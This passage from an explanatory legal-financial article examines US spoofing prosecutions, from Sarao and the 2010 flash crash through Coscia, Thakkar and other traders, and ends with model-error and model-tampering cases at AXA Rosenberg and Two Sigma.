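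The indictment contained 22 counts: ten of commodities fraud, ten of price manipulation, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing. The wire fraud count covered his whole scheme from 2009 to 2014, including the day of the crash. The spoofing count concerned five orders on 10 March 2014. A spoofing count could not have covered the crash, because the ban on spoofing did not take effect until July 2011.

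Under his *Plea Agreement* (2016) with the U.S. Department of Justice, Navinder Sarao forfeited $12,871,587.26, his gains from four spoofing techniques. The *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, ended the CFTC's civil case. It required him to surrender the same gains, with credit for whatever he paid in the criminal case, and to pay a penalty of twice those gains. It also permanently banned him from trading futures. Both sums were based on his gains, not on the roughly $1 trillion that briefly disappeared from share prices.

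At the time of the plea, the Fortune journalist David Morris (2016) reported that Sarao could expect 78 to 97 months in prison. On 28 January 2020, Judge Virginia Kendall instead sentenced him to the four months he had already served in a British jail in 2015 and a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020).

Prosecutors had asked the judge not to send him back to prison. They cited his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome and his confession as soon as he was caught, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*. He had also given them "extraordinary cooperation" by explaining how spoofing worked and helping with cases against other traders. Kendall accepted these reasons but thought the crime serious enough to require some punishment. She said she had expected a criminal mastermind but found a man living in a childhood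 bedroom full of stuffed animals. None of the reported grounds for leniency concerned whether he had caused the crash.

### What the government said he contributed

On 6 May Sarao ran his program continuously from 12:17 p.m. to 2:40 p.m. New York time, which was unusually long for him. According to the CFTC's complaint, it maintained five and later six sell orders, totalling 3,000 and then 3,600 contracts. They represented between $170 million and just over $200 million of "persistent downward pressure", and 20 to 29 per cent of all the sell orders in the book. By 2:40 his orders were almost as large as all the buy orders combined. He then cancelled them, and the steepest part of the crash began a minute or two later.

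The government did not allege that Sarao's activity alone caused the crash. In its press release, the CFTC (2015) claimed that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which "contributed to market conditions that led to the Flash Crash". The complaint links the imbalance to a 3.61 per cent fall in the E-mini, but that fall happened while his program was running, before the crash itself. LaBerta made the boldest claim, stating in a heading that Sarao's activity "Contributed to the Flash Crash". He reasoned that the CFTC and SEC had named the imbalance as one of several causes, and that Sarao had added to it.

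Sarao admitted all the allegations in the CFTC's complaint, whereas Knight had settled without admitting anything. According to the CFTC (2016), he admitted successfully manipulating the price of the E-mini on at least twelve days, including 6 May. In the consent order, he also agreed that he had contributed to the imbalance that day. The order cites the regulators' preliminary report for the claim that this imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which, along with other events, contributed to the fall in prices. The plea agreement describes his orders on 6 May but does not attribute any part of the crash to them.

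Sarao's admission in his plea deal is good evidence of what he did and intended, but much weaker evidence of what caused the crash, because he was in no better position to know that than anyone else. No trial ever tested the government's expert evidence on the cause.

### Could his orders have caused it?

The government's view rests mainly on those experts. LaBerta relied on an unnamed professor and on a consulting firm that analysed the trading data. For a sample of days in April and May 2010, the firm found that the order book was out of balance by about 500 contracts on average when Sarao's program was off, and that sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 3,000 when it was on. The professor concluded that the price was artificially low while the program was running and typically rebounded when it stopped. The CFTC also filed an affidavit from Terry Hendershott, who may have been the same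 professor. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Hendershott suggested that Sarao's orders may have been partly responsible for the crash.

The economist Aldrich, the law professor Grundfest and the astronomer Laughlin tested this with CME's record of every change to the ten best prices on each side of the order book, timed to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders heavily outweighed buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices some distance from the best offer, where Sarao put his. Over a variety of days, they found "little to no relationship" between imbalances that deep in the book and later price movements, and any effect they did find was minuscule. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash and agreed with the staff report that a nervous market and the way Waddell & Reed carried out its sale were enough to explain it.

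Aldrich said the spoofing allegations against Sarao were "100 percent correct" in UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market 'flash crash'*.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled, because Sarao did not need large price movements to make money. On 4 May he made about $13.50 on each contract he bought and sold, little more than one tick. According to the consent order, the price fell by an average of just over one tick while his program was running. During the crash, the E-mini fell by about 200 ticks in under five minutes. So his orders could have moved prices enough to make him rich while contributing little to the crash.

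His program did run for far longer than usual on 6 May, and a small effect may matter more when buyers are scarce. But the price collapsed after he cancelled his orders at 2:40. If they had been holding it down, it should have recovered, as the government's own expert found it usually did when he cancelled. The government could reply that buyers had already been frightened away, and that he continued spoofing manually until 2:45. Aldrich and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out an explanation of this kind. Nobody outside the trading firms knows which signals their programs responded to, and some may have reacted to orders deep in the book.

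Kirilenko and colleagues used CME's confidential audit trail, which identifies the account on each side of every trade. It covers more than a million trades on 6 May by 15,422 traders, 16 of whom they classified as high-frequency traders. Those 16 responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before it, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour. This is evidence against the popular idea that high-frequency traders suddenly behaved differently and set off the crash. It fits the theory that a big enough burst of selling can overwhelm short-term dealers even without bad news.

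The study provides almost no evidence about Sarao, however, because it uses records of trades, and nearly all his false orders were cancelled before they traded. It also isn't independent confirmation of the staff report, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study, whose lead author worked at the CFTC.

Other research suggests that the market was in trouble before the big sale began. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found that "order-flow toxicity", a measure of the risk of trading against someone better informed, was abnormal in the hours before the crash. Those hours overlap with Sarao's longest run, but the finding does not show that he caused the toxicity.

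On this evidence, the large sale is the most likely main trigger. Sarao probably made a fragile market slightly more fragile, though he may have had no effect.

### Guilty of something else

The courts punished Sarao for deceiving other traders for profit, and he would have been just as guilty if prices had risen on 6 May. The CFTC identified eleven other days on which he successfully manipulated the price, and no flash crash occurred on any of them. He may not have been a cause of the crash, and the firm whose order probably did most to start it apparently did nothing unlawful, so the outcome looks unjust if punishment is supposed to follow harm.

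Waddell & Reed's orders were honest. The firm wanted to sell, as its orders indicated, and anybody who bought from it got what the order offered. Sarao's orders misled other traders about supply, which is a good reason to punish him even if the honest orders did far more damage.

Aldrich and colleagues argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao's trading, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that it would have such an effect. This would be a strong defence if someone had sued him for carelessly causing the crash, but it was no defence to spoofing, which depends on intent.

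The arrangement still leaves the gap that Yadav saw in intent-based rules, since nobody held the seller responsible. But making such a trader pay for the whole crash would be hard to defend. The loss depended on how thousands of other traders and programs reacted, and no fund could afford to hedge if it risked a $1 trillion bill. A modest duty to set a price limit on very large automated orders would be more reasonable, since a regulator could enforce it without proving what caused any particular crash.

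Confusing guilt with causation is also dangerous. If people believe that a spoofer caused the flash crash, they may expect prosecuting spoofers to prevent the next one. Aldrich and colleagues worried about this and advised policymakers to rely on the staff report, whose explanation does not depend on Sarao.

### What changed in the markets

The most direct response was the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading after a sharp price movement. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. If a share fell quickly from $40, trading would pause at about $36 instead of continuing as the price dropped to a cent.

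The main argument for this approach was that prices began to recover immediately after the five-second pause in the E-mini. Aldrich and colleagues were less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of some share trades reached the market up to 90 seconds late during the crash, and that the recovery began just after the system started to label such reports as delayed. They did not know whether the delays helped drive buyers away or were only a symptom of frantic trading.

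In 2012 the SEC approved "limit up-limit down" to replace the single-share circuit breakers. It prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. Regulators also tightened the older circuit breakers that halt the entire stock market, so that a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 triggers the first halt.

CME had asked for an end to "stub quotes", orders at absurd prices, such as a penny, that market makers left in the order book because they had to quote some price. The SEC banned them later in 2010. The ban, like circuit breakers, limits the damage from a crash whether a spoofer, a mutual fund or a software error starts it.

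Other changes were meant to help investigators. The SEC (2011) required anyone who traded at least 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a month, or who passed a lower daily threshold, to register as a large trader. It had first proposed this rule shortly before the crash. Each large trader received an identification number, which its brokers had to record with its trades. The SEC also planned a consolidated audit trail to bring together records of orders from across the stock market.

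Better records alone would not have stopped Sarao. Every order he placed at CME already carried a code that identified him, and both CME and his broker had questioned his trading before the crash. According to the law firm Hagens Berman, the American cases against him began with a whistleblower it represented.

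## How do courts find criminal intent in a trading program?

Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what he intended when his program placed an order. Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader, went to trial. Histed, Martinez and Bond (2018), in *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial*, knew of no one who had faced criminal charges for spoofing in US futures markets before him. Histed had supervised the investigation as a prosecutor. A Chicago jury convicted Coscia in 2015. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, upheld the conviction for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois.

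Two programs placed and cancelled hundreds of thousands of orders for Coscia, nearly every one within a second, so he cannot have thought about each individually. Prosecutors still had to prove what he intended when the programs placed them.

### The wording of the ban

Congress banned spoofing on futures exchanges in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". The ban also covers conduct that has the character of spoofing or is commonly known by that name in the trade. Knowingly breaking the ban is a crime.

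Suppose two traders each offer to sell 100 gold contracts and withdraw the offer two seconds later. The first wanted to sell but changed her mind when she saw a news report. The second never wanted to sell and only wanted people to see the offer. The exchange's records of the two orders may be identical, yet only the second trader has committed a crime.

### One round of trading in copper

Coscia began the trading at issue in August 2011, within weeks of the ban taking effect, and continued for about ten weeks. In each round, his program first placed a small order at a price slightly better for him than the market price. It then placed much larger orders on the other side of the market to move the market price towards the small order's price.

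Ripple described a round in copper futures. The exchange's notation leaves out the decimal point, so 32755 means $3.2755 a pound, and prices move in ticks of 5.

| | Small order | Large orders on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Sell 5 contracts at 32755 | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | Sold 5 at 32755 |
| Buying back | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 contracts in total, at 32770, then 32765 | Bought 5 at 32750 |

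The large buy orders made demand for copper look strong, and someone bought Coscia's five contracts at 32755. The large sell orders then made copper look plentiful, and someone sold him five at 32750. The program immediately cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second.

A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds of metal, so one tick on five contracts was worth $62.50. At that rate, Coscia would have needed 22,400 rounds to make his total of $1.4 million. His programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times and placed over 450,000 large orders.

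Other traders lost money because of this. A witness from the trading firm Citadel testified that the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets thought his firm had "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars". Nobody could realistically trace every loss through thousands of anonymous trades, so the trial judge used Coscia's gain as an estimate of the losses when sentencing him to 36 months in prison.

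### The design and the trading record

Coscia had commissioned the two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from a designer called Jeremiah Park. Park, whom prosecutors did not charge, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean getting a reaction from other firms' algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

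- A set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds.
- Someone had traded with part of the large orders.
- The small order had traded completely.

A time limit alone is weak evidence of intent, since many honest orders expire within milliseconds. Cancelling the large order once the small one has traded is more suspicious, but a trader who wanted only one of the two trades might do the same. The rule to cancel after a partial trade is much harder to explain innocently. Someone who wants to buy 50 contracts still wants the other 40 after getting the first ten, but Coscia's program would cancel them. Judge Ripple concluded that the three conditions together "clearly indicate an intent to cancel".

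Before the trial, the CFTC asked Coscia under oath why the program cancelled large orders that were at risk of trading but not small ones. "That's just how it was programmed," he answered. At trial he added that there was less risk that way, which he had thought was common sense. The risk he was avoiding was that somebody would accept his offer. He also told the CFTC that he had watched the screen for a long time and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, which is why spoofing works.

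Coscia's trading record matched the design of his program. On CME's exchange, other traders filled (traded with) 35.61 per cent of his small orders and 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders normally cancel 98 per cent of their orders. If so, about 2 per cent of their orders are filled. That is 25 times the rate for his large orders but far below the rate for his small ones, so he could get orders filled when he wanted to.

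John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, where Coscia also used the programs, found this combination very unusual. Most traders place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Of the traders Redman looked at, only Coscia cancelled large orders at a completely different rate from small ones. Only 0.57 per cent of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

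Ripple accepted that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing. The statistics alone could have other explanations, such as a large order failing to trade because it was badly priced. The cancellation rules largely remove that doubt, because they show Coscia's program would have cancelled the order even if someone had started to trade with it.

### Coscia's arguments

Coscia's main defence was that his orders were real, because anyone quick enough could trade against them. He said this had happened thousands of times. Judge Ripple replied, in the prosecution's words, that Coscia "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". Coscia had to honour any trade that resulted, but he was still deceiving people about whether he wanted to trade.

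Two trial courts had accepted similar defences in other cases, reasoning that a bid misleads no one if the trader is willing to honour it. Ripple distinguished those cases because neither involved a program built to move the price with large orders and keep those orders from being filled.

Coscia also argued that the ban was unconstitutionally vague. A US criminal law is invalid if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it lets the authorities enforce it arbitrarily. He said Congress had relied on an industry definition that did not exist, because it put "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to what the trade calls it, and that the CFTC had issued no rule to fill the gap. Ripple thought neither point mattered, because Congress had put its own definition in the brackets.

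A more difficult argument compared Coscia's orders to others that traders may lawfully cancel, such as fill-or-kill orders, which are cancelled unless the whole order trades at once. Ripple answered that traders design such orders to trade under certain conditions, whereas Coscia designed his to avoid trading. That distinction isn't entirely clear, since Coscia's program also cancelled on certain conditions, and a few of his large orders did trade. But the conditions had different purposes, because someone who places a fill-or-kill order hopes it will trade, while Coscia planned for his large orders not to.

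Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, former precious metals traders at JPMorgan, made a version of this argument in 2025. They claimed that the crime required an unconditional intent to cancel, and that the evidence showed, at most, an intent to cancel if their genuine order on the other side traded. In *United States v. Gregg Smith*, Judge Kirsch (2025) noted that the trial judge had given the jury that unconditional test and the jury had still convicted them. He wrote that waiting for the genuine order to trade was "the whole point of spoofing". He added that a trader with a conditional intent to trade does not intend to cancel when placing the order. This should protect an ordinary market maker whose program withdraws a quote when prices move, provided the firm would have been willing to trade at the quoted price.

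Ripple also says that having to prove intent would restrain prosecutors. This is only partly reassuring, because prosecutors without a witness like Park have to infer intent from trading patterns, and honest traders fear someone will misread theirs.

### Trials without a program

Andre Flotron traded precious metals for the Swiss bank UBS. US prosecutors brought seven charges against him in Connecticut, but the judge dismissed six before trial because they had been filed in the wrong district, according to A&O Shearman's *Connecticut Jury Acquits Former Trader Of Spoofing-Related Charges* (2018). The remaining charge was conspiracy to commit commodities fraud, so prosecutors had to prove that Flotron had agreed with someone else to commit the fraud. In April 2018 the jury found him not guilty after a few hours. It was the first acquittal in a spoofing case since the ban, according to Rubin's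 *Ex-UBS Metals Trader Acquitted in Spoofing Case* (2018).

The prosecution had chat messages, e-mails, several hundred examples of suspicious trading, and testimony from two of Flotron's former colleagues, Mike Chan and Sergio Soler, who testified in return for a promise that they would not be prosecuted. "The pattern speaks for itself," a prosecutor told the jury. A defence expert testified that Chan cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate and that Flotron was much better at getting them filled. Flotron's lawyer called the case "prosecution by statistics" and complained that the examples were drawn from hundreds of thousands of trades. He also pointed out that prosecutors had not asked Chan and Soler whether they had conspired with Flotron. Histed and colleagues concluded that the government probably could not win on statistics and trading patterns alone.

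James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, who traded precious metals for Deutsche Bank, went on trial in Chicago in September 2020. They had entered their orders by hand. Some of their trading came before the ban on spoofing, so prosecutors charged them with wire fraud, a much older offence, and had to show that the false orders misled people. *Appendix* (2022) contains the opinions of the trial judge, Tharp, and the appeal judge, Flaum, which set out the evidence.

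The jury saw 61 trading sequences. In one, on 12 February 2010, Vorley was trying to buy fifteen gold contracts, but the price rose above his bid before he could buy the last four. He placed eleven visible orders to sell ten contracts each, which together made up 58.8 per cent of the visible order book. The market price fell from about $1,088.45 to $1,088.30, and he bought the remaining four contracts almost immediately.

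David Liew, a colleague who had pleaded guilty, testified that such orders were real in that other traders could accept them, but "fake in the sense of the intention". He spread false orders over several prices because a series of small orders looked more natural than a single large one. He had also warned Chanu when Chanu's false bids were so close to the market price that somebody might trade with them. Like Park's evidence about partial trades, the warning showed that the traders regarded a trade in these orders as an accident.

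The defence argued that an order communicates only a price, a quantity and a type of metal. CME allowed traders to cancel orders whenever they liked, but a CME director testified that the exchange's rules had always prohibited placing an order with the intent not to trade it. Flaum agreed that traders who place an order do not promise to keep it open. But the order does signal that they want to buy or sell, and Vorley and Chanu had concealed that they did not.

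After sending several notes reporting deadlock, the jury convicted Vorley on three counts of wire fraud and Chanu on seven. It acquitted them of the other charges, including conspiracy. Each was sentenced to a year and a day.

Colleagues testified for the prosecution in both Flotron's trial and that of Vorley and Chanu, so insider testimony alone does not explain the different results. How closely the defendants' trading resembled their colleagues' may have mattered. The government's expert found that Vorley's and Chanu's trading closely resembled Liew's, while Flotron's expert told the jury that Flotron's trading differed sharply from Chan's. At the trial of Smith and Nowak, a former colleague called Smith's trading "carbon copies" of his own spoofing. Another had seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen when someone traded with one of his false orders.

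The charge probably mattered at least as much to Flotron's acquittal. He was tried only for conspiracy, and the juries that convicted Vorley, Chanu, Smith and Nowak of other offences acquitted all four of conspiracy. His acquittal is therefore weak evidence that the jurors believed his orders were honest.

The statistics in the successful prosecutions look much alike:

| Trader | Genuine orders filled | Suspect orders filled |
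|---|---|---|
| Coscia, on CME | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Coscia, on the Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |
| Vorley and Chanu | close to 90% | 0.2% |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

Such figures require caution. Those for Smith and Nowak come from a set of 100 trading episodes, and anyone who selects episodes in which a trader cancelled large orders will find that few of those orders traded. The figures are more convincing because, as Kirsch noted, the two men's wider trading showed the same pattern. Even so, their jury deliberated for a week and reported a deadlock before convicting them.

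### Spoofing cases in 2025 and 2026

The Seventh Circuit has repeatedly sided with prosecutors. It upheld Vorley's and Chanu's convictions in 2022, those of two more metals traders in 2023 (Justia, *United States v. Bases*), and those of Smith, Nowak and their former colleague Christopher Jordan in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear Vorley's and Chanu's appeals, according to ABI's *Supreme Court Rejects Appeals by Ex-Deutsche Bank Traders Convicted of 'Spoofing'*, but that does not mean it endorsed the lower court's reasoning. Prosecutors have brought most futures spoofing cases in Chicago, presumably because CME's servers are there. As a result, much of the law comes from the Seventh Circuit, and other federal appeals courts do not have to follow it.

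The 2025 decision also rejected the argument that spoofing is not fraud because the people who trade with a spoofer get the contract they agreed to, at the agreed price. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected the same reasoning in a case about a contractor who won painting work by lying about where it would buy its supplies. Jordan also pointed out that, although he admitted spoofing, he had told an FBI agent that he "did not think what he was doing was wrong". Kirsch held that this was irrelevant because a person can intend to deceive without knowing that the deception is illegal.

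The CFTC's separate civil case against Smith and Nowak ended in December 2025 with consent judgments. Smith has to pay $200,000, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*.

Prosecutors have continued to bring criminal cases. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, the alleged founder of Greenroots Capital Management, pleaded guilty to securities fraud involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing and agreed to forfeit over $1.3 million, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. He faced up to five years in prison (Appel, 2026, *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison*). The SEC (2026), which settled a parallel civil case, alleged that he had manipulated more than 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts, which represent shares in foreign companies. These receipts are securities, so prosecutors would not naturally have charged him under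 the ban used against Coscia, which covers futures and swaps.

The SEC has also pursued individuals without a criminal trial. One trader agreed to pay more than $357,000 over false orders for options (Chmiel, *How One Trader's Spoofing Scheme Cost Him $357K in Penalties*, 2025). A medical resident allegedly made nearly $374,000 by trading shares outside normal hours through friends' and relatives' accounts (Chmiel, *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K*, 2025). These defendants settled or pleaded guilty, so their cases add little to what Coscia's trial established about proving intent.

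### From the rule to the intent

Coscia had asked for a program that would use large orders as decoys. The program contained rules for withdrawing those orders before they could trade in full, and the trading record shows that it worked as he had asked. His conviction rested on the inference that whenever he ran the program, he intended to cancel the large orders it was about to place. Ripple called this a "present intent to always cancel the large orders".

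Coscia's intent covered each order that his program placed according to his plan, so the prosecution did not have to show that he was thinking about copper during the two-thirds of a second in which the program sold and bought back five contracts. Similarly, someone who sets a machine to send a thousand false invoices intends every one of them to deceive, even without reading any.

The program made Coscia's position worse because he had planned its cancellations in advance. A trader who cancels orders by hand can claim to have changed his mind each time, and prosecutors need testimony from colleagues, messages and statistics to prove otherwise.

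But this inference holds only because Coscia ordered the rule. If Park had mistakenly written the program to cancel after a partial trade, and Coscia hadn't known, the exchange's records could have looked the same, but the rule would not have been evidence of what Coscia wanted.

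## When is the programmer liable?

Jeremiah Park, who wrote Michael Coscia's programs, testified against him and never faced charges. Jitesh Thakkar, whose company wrote software for Navinder Sarao, went on trial. He was the first non-trader the US Justice Department had prosecuted for a spoofing-based crime, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019).

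A developer usually places no orders, so the government has to rely on aiding and abetting. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, someone who wilfully helps another person break the law is responsible as if they had broken it themselves. Most of the argument in Thakkar's case was about what he knew.

### An order that stayed last in the queue

Thakkar founded Edge Financial Technologies, an Illinois company with up to four software developers. Sarao first asked Edge for help in October 2011, seventeen months after the flash crash, so Edge's software cannot have contributed to it. The trading named in the charges took place in 2013.

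Sarao wanted a function called "Back-of-Book", which the CFTC described in its January 2018 civil complaint against Edge and Thakkar. When several traders offer E-mini contracts at the same price, CME's system fills the earliest order first, so traders who want their orders filled try to be near the front of the queue. Back-of-Book kept Sarao's orders at the back by exploiting the fact that an order lost its place in CME's queue if the trader made it bigger, but not if the trader made it smaller.

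Suppose Sarao offered to sell 300 contracts, with 500 ahead of his in the queue. If another trader then joined behind him with 50, the program would cut Sarao's order to 299 and raise it to 300 again. CME's system would treat the enlarged order as new and put it behind all 550 contracts. Other traders would still see a large quantity for sale, but they would be less likely to buy Sarao's contracts.

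If someone did trade against the order, a second feature cancelled the rest of it. Sarao asked for the program to delete the order after the first trade, "whether that clip is a 1 lot or 100 lot" (a lot is one contract). Coscia's programs had a similar rule, which helped convict him.

On 25 February 2013, Sarao used Back-of-Book for three orders, each to sell 796 contracts worth about $60 million. The program resized the orders 37 times in all, and they stayed in the order book for 12, 24 and 46 seconds without trading. In the same millisecond that Sarao cancelled the first order, he bought 796 contracts at the price he had been pretending to sell at.

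### What Thakkar could have known

Thakkar hoped to sell the application to other customers too, so Edge first offered to write it for $12,500, which he called "sort of below cost". The January 2012 contract set the price at $24,200 and kept Edge's right to resell the code. Thakkar noted in the contract that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit on the join orders". An order is "hit" when someone trades with it, and join orders were a type that could use Back-of-Book.

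The CFTC cited that sentence as evidence that Thakkar understood the plan. It also quoted Sarao's complaint that constantly resizing an order by one contract "started to look a little strange". Sarao wanted the function to respond only when a larger order joined the queue, which suggests he was trying to hide what it did. In October 2012 he told Thakkar that his orders were trading because the automatic cancellation had failed, and Thakkar tested the feature himself. Edge was still repairing the application in January 2015 and charged about $4,000 for that work.

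Thakkar had designed trading software for many years. From March 2012 he sat on a CFTC subcommittee on high-frequency trading, where his working group discussed spoofing. His work there is weak evidence of what he understood when he delivered the first version in November 2011, but better evidence of what he understood during the later repairs.

His defence was that he was not a trader. He had passed Sarao's specifications to his employees, who built what the customer asked for, and none of them knew that Sarao planned to commit a crime. He had never met Sarao in person and received no share of his profits.

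It is hard to think of an honest reason to want an order that is always last in the queue and disappears as soon as anyone trades with it. Someone with Thakkar's experience could probably have realized this. But a programmer concentrating on making a feature work may not ask what it is for, and the jury had to decide whether Thakkar actually knew.

### The criminal trial

Prosecutors charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, for trading on 25 February and 8 March 2013, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. He asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. The National Law Review reported that the court refused in August 2018 in a summary order, which offers other programmers little guidance.

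The trial began in Chicago on 1 April 2019, with Sarao as the main witness. He had pleaded guilty and was awaiting sentencing, so he had good reason to help the prosecution. He testified that he was confident Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the software was for. But he conceded that the two had never agreed to spoof the market, that he did not think they were colluding to commit crimes, and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders.

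During the trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because prosecutors had not produced enough evidence of an agreement. The judge left the two counts of aiding and abetting spoofing to the jury because aiding and abetting does not require an agreement. For example, a locksmith who cuts a key to help a customer he knows is a burglar may be guilty even if the two never discuss the burglary.

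The jurors deliberated for more than a day and could not agree. Ten of the twelve reportedly favoured acquittal (Perkins Coie, *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial*, 2019). On 23 April the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the charges instead of holding a second trial, and he did (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019).

The jury deadlocked, so the case did not establish that writing such a program is lawful. The ten jurors may have believed that Thakkar knew nothing, or only that prosecutors had failed to prove he did. The prosecution had the customer's testimony, his e-mails and a contract recording that he did not want his orders to trade, but persuaded at most two jurors. Prosecutors will often have less evidence than this against a developer.

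### Thakkar cleared, Edge penalised

The CFTC had paused its civil case during the criminal proceedings and resumed it in September 2019. The case settled a year later, on very different terms for Thakkar and his company. The CFTC agreed to dismiss its claims against Thakkar "with prejudice", meaning it could not bring them again, and each side paid its own costs (Rosen (2020), in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*).

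Edge accepted a finding that it had programmed Back-of-Book knowing that Sarao planned to use it for spoofing. The *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020) required the company to give up its $24,200 fee and pay a penalty of twice that amount, for a total of $72,600. The order also barred Edge for two years from doing programming work for trading on CFTC-regulated markets, and permanently from selling or possessing software containing Back-of-Book.

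This outcome is odd because a company knows only what its people know. Thakkar was Edge's president, and the CFTC had alleged that he directed the work. If Edge knew about the spoofing, he is the obvious person to have known.

The settlement avoided this problem by leaving Thakkar out of the findings. The consent order attributes the line about not wanting to be hit to unnamed "Edge employees", although the complaint had attributed it to Thakkar. The CFTC had also alleged that Thakkar had the opportunity to watch Sarao trade during web meetings, but the order found only that Edge employees had watched Sarao place orders in a simulation.

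The result was probably a bargain in which the CFTC obtained a finding against a software company and Thakkar avoided a personal penalty and the risk of another trial. The lower standard of proof in civil cases does not explain it, because no court weighed the evidence against Edge under either the civil or the criminal standard. The ban may not have mattered much to Edge, since the order let it sell its other assets as part of winding down the business.

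James McDonald, the CFTC's enforcement director, nevertheless presented the result as "establishing that entities can be held civilly liable" for this kind of help. He called it a "case of first impression", meaning one that raises a question no court has decided, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020). But Edge settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the case shows only that the CFTC is willing to pursue software companies, not how a court would rule if a company contested the claims.

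### Why did Park escape charges?

Thakkar's prosecutors said that Park, unlike Thakkar, had not known his customer intended any wrongdoing, Perkins Coie reported. That is hard to reconcile with Park's own evidence that Coscia had asked him for a decoy, which describes spoofing more openly than the line in Edge's contract. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Update from the Coscia Trial*, prosecutors in that case also planned to use notes that Park wrote by hand while Coscia explained what he wanted. They said the notes would show that Coscia intended one program's orders never to trade.

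Timing may have helped Park. Coscia began using the programs within weeks of the spoofing ban taking effect, so Park presumably designed them at least partly before then. Edge, by contrast, began work on its software after the ban and supported it for more than three years.

Park was also useful to the prosecution. Coscia was fighting the charges, and Park could tell the jury what Coscia had asked for. Prosecutors did not need Thakkar's testimony to convict Sarao, who had already pleaded guilty. Their explanation for not charging Park may have been sincere, but other developers cannot safely rely on it, because a decision not to charge sets no precedent.

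### Hiding someone else's mistake

Barr Rosenberg was a pioneer of investing by computer model. His firms, known together as AXA Rosenberg, used his model to choose shares for clients largely without human involvement. In April 2007 the firm that developed the model introduced a new component for measuring risk. Two programmers made a mistake when they connected this component to the optimizer, the part of the model that recommended a portfolio.

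Some of the risk figures reached the optimizer as percentages and others as decimals. The code was supposed to convert the decimals to percentages but missed some, so a risk of 5 per cent could arrive as 0.05 and count for a hundredth of what it should. The firm had run simulations, but nobody independently checked the programmers' code, according to the SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011). The error affected 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million.

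An employee found the error in June 2009 and urged an immediate fix. The SEC found that Rosenberg told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and to leave it in place until the next version of the model was ready. When a director asked in October about the model's poor results, Rosenberg said he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. By November the firm had corrected the code, and an employee told the chief executive. Clients did not hear about the error until April 2010.

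Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying these findings. He paid $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the investment industry. The firms paid $25 million in penalties, and clients recovered their losses. The SEC (2012) described the cases as the first enforcement actions to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model. The SEC charged nobody else. It did not name the two programmers, and it spared a senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with the investigation.

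Rosenberg had written the original model, but the SEC penalised him for concealing the error from clients, not for writing bad code. As an investment adviser, he owed them a duty to disclose important facts. Other employees kept the secret for months on his orders and faced no charges, so the case does not show that any programmer who stays silent about a bug is liable. The SEC's order against him also did not distinguish between losses that built up during the two years when nobody knew about the error and losses that followed his instruction to keep it secret.

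### Changing a model in secret

Jian Wu built models that predicted share prices for Two Sigma, a New York investment firm. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly altered at least fourteen of these models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly claimed that they produced original forecasts when his changes had made them effectively copy other Two Sigma models.

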